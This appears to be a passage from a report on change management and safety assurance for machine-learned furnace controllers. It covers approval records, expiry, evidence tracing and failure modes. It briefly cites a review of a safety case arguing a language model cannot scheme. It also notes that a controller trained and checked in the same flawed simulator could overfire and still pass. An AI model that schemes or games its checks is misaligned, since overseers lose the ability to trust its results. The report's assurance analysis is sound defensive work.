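| Changed behaviour | At high oil flow, opens the fuel valve 2 to 4 points further than version 46 |
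| Limits met | Low oil flow: at most 0.8 points further open (limit 2). Faulty thermometer: tubes reach 585 °C (limit 600 °C) |
| Limit exceeded | Normal running: differs by more than 2 points in 6.1% of cases (limit 5%) |
| Safety impact | Tubes run at 571 °C instead of 552 °C at full firing. The shut-off still acts in time |
| Authorised by | A named engineer and a named operator, neither from the team that runs the pipeline |
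| Staff informed | Every shift, before installation: expect more fuel at high oil flow |
| Expires | 14 June next year, or when anyone modifies furnace 3 |
| Way back | Version 57, tested on the furnace as it is now, or the PID controller |

Most of the entries correspond to items on the typical change form in OSHA's guidance. The main additions are the comparison with a reference version and the measured limits. For a version on the automatic route, software could fill in everything except the technical basis, and the approval would come from the team that set the envelope.

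The technical basis matters because carbon insulates the tubes, and the controller has learned to burn more fuel to keep the oil hot. This controls the oil temperature accurately but makes the metal hotter. If several records in a row show the tubes running a few degrees hotter, an engineer should clean the tubes instead of accepting another version of the controller.

The expiry date makes the approval temporary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines a safety argument for a language model, recommends that reviewers ask how long such an argument remains valid and why, and says the argument should explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. When the furnace approval expired, automatic updates would stop, but the current version would keep running as long as it met the limits. If it no longer met them, operators would switch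 to the PID controller. Spread over the year, 40 renewals come to about one every nine days.

### Tracing which evidence has lapsed

An engineer who fits a larger fuel valve has to find every conclusion that depended on the old valve. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) propose finding such conclusions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They tag each piece of evidence and, where possible, write it as a formula that software can check.

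Their example is a driverless vehicle in a factory. If its camera wrongly detects an obstacle, the vehicle stops suddenly. They treat this as harmless because any vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance. If the factory introduces a vehicle that takes longer to stop, a search for the tag "braking distance" finds the assumption, and the formula shows whether it still holds. For the furnace, a search for "fuel valve" should find the calculation that the shut-off acts before the tubes reach their limit.

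Cheng and colleagues then distinguish three cases. If all the evidence still holds, the engineer updates the stored values and closes the task. If some has lapsed, more data or retraining may restore it. If the argument no longer fits, people probably have to rewrite it. The plant's scheme is similar, except that the plant also reviews versions whose behaviour has changed for no obvious reason. Their prototype highlights invalid evidence, but Cheng and colleagues do not report how often it misses some. A search also cannot find what nobody tagged, such as a bot detector's dependence on a database query.

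The structure of a safety argument affects how much of it has to change with a new version. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) separates the hazards of driving from the errors of the vehicle's perception software, and multiplies their rates to put an upper limit on the chance of a crash. Salay and colleagues intend this structure to stay stable when the software changes. The low-flow calculation above has a similar form. Retraining changes only the 1 in 1,000, while a new valve could also change the other factors. The paper works through a detailed example but does not follow a series of real updates.

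The pipeline needs its own safety argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety templates for Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory. The templates divide the case for adapting a system into claims about the changes agreed, their implementation and deployment, and the infrastructure used to make them. A plant could easily overlook the infrastructure, but if a programmer changes how the pipeline cleans sensor data, all 40 controllers may change the following week. The templates list reasons why each claim might be wrong, and experts examined parts of the templates in workshops.

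There are still no general rules for deciding how much of an argument to renew. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only a local check if the component still behaves as the rest of the system requires. Other changes can invalidate several claims at once. The paper calls for research on how to tell these cases apart.

### Where the scheme could fail

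Nobody appears to have tried the whole scheme in a plant. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) outlines the most complete comparable process, for driverless trains. Each new version goes through simulation, tests on the train's hardware, a trial in shadow mode and a trial in control of the train on test tracks, then an independent safety assessment before release. The paper lists unsolved problems in automating many of these steps. An independent assessment every week would be too slow for the furnaces, but a day in shadow mode would be practical.

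Evidence from related fields is also limited. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) finds that most researchers test updates offline and that methods for checking a model in real time after an update are scarce. One exception is a predictive controller that accepts only updates that meet conditions for stability. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers models that predict the results of a machine's actions, reports little direct evidence for automatic re-certification. It also warns that successful adaptation does not show that the updated model is still safe.

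The simulator is probably the weakest part. If the plant checked the limits in the same simulator it used to train the controller, and that simulator underestimated tube temperature, the controller would learn to fire too hard and still pass the check. The plant should test new versions in a separate simulator, change that simulator only through MOC, and compare it regularly with furnace measurements.

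Testing each controller alone also misses their effects on one another. If several furnaces share a gas supply, one controller that opens its valve faster can lower the pressure for the rest. Forty controllers make 780 pairs, too many to test every week, but engineers can identify the pairs that share fuel, oil or steam. If they updated connected furnaces on different days, they could at least tell which new version caused a problem.

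Finally, the annual renewal can bring back creeping change. If each renewal adopts the current version as the new reference, and each reference may differ from the last by 5%, the total after ten years is

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

The plant should therefore keep every old reference version and have the review team compare each proposed new one with all of them. The team may have good reason to accept a large difference, since the furnace will also have changed in ten years. But the team should have to write that reason down.
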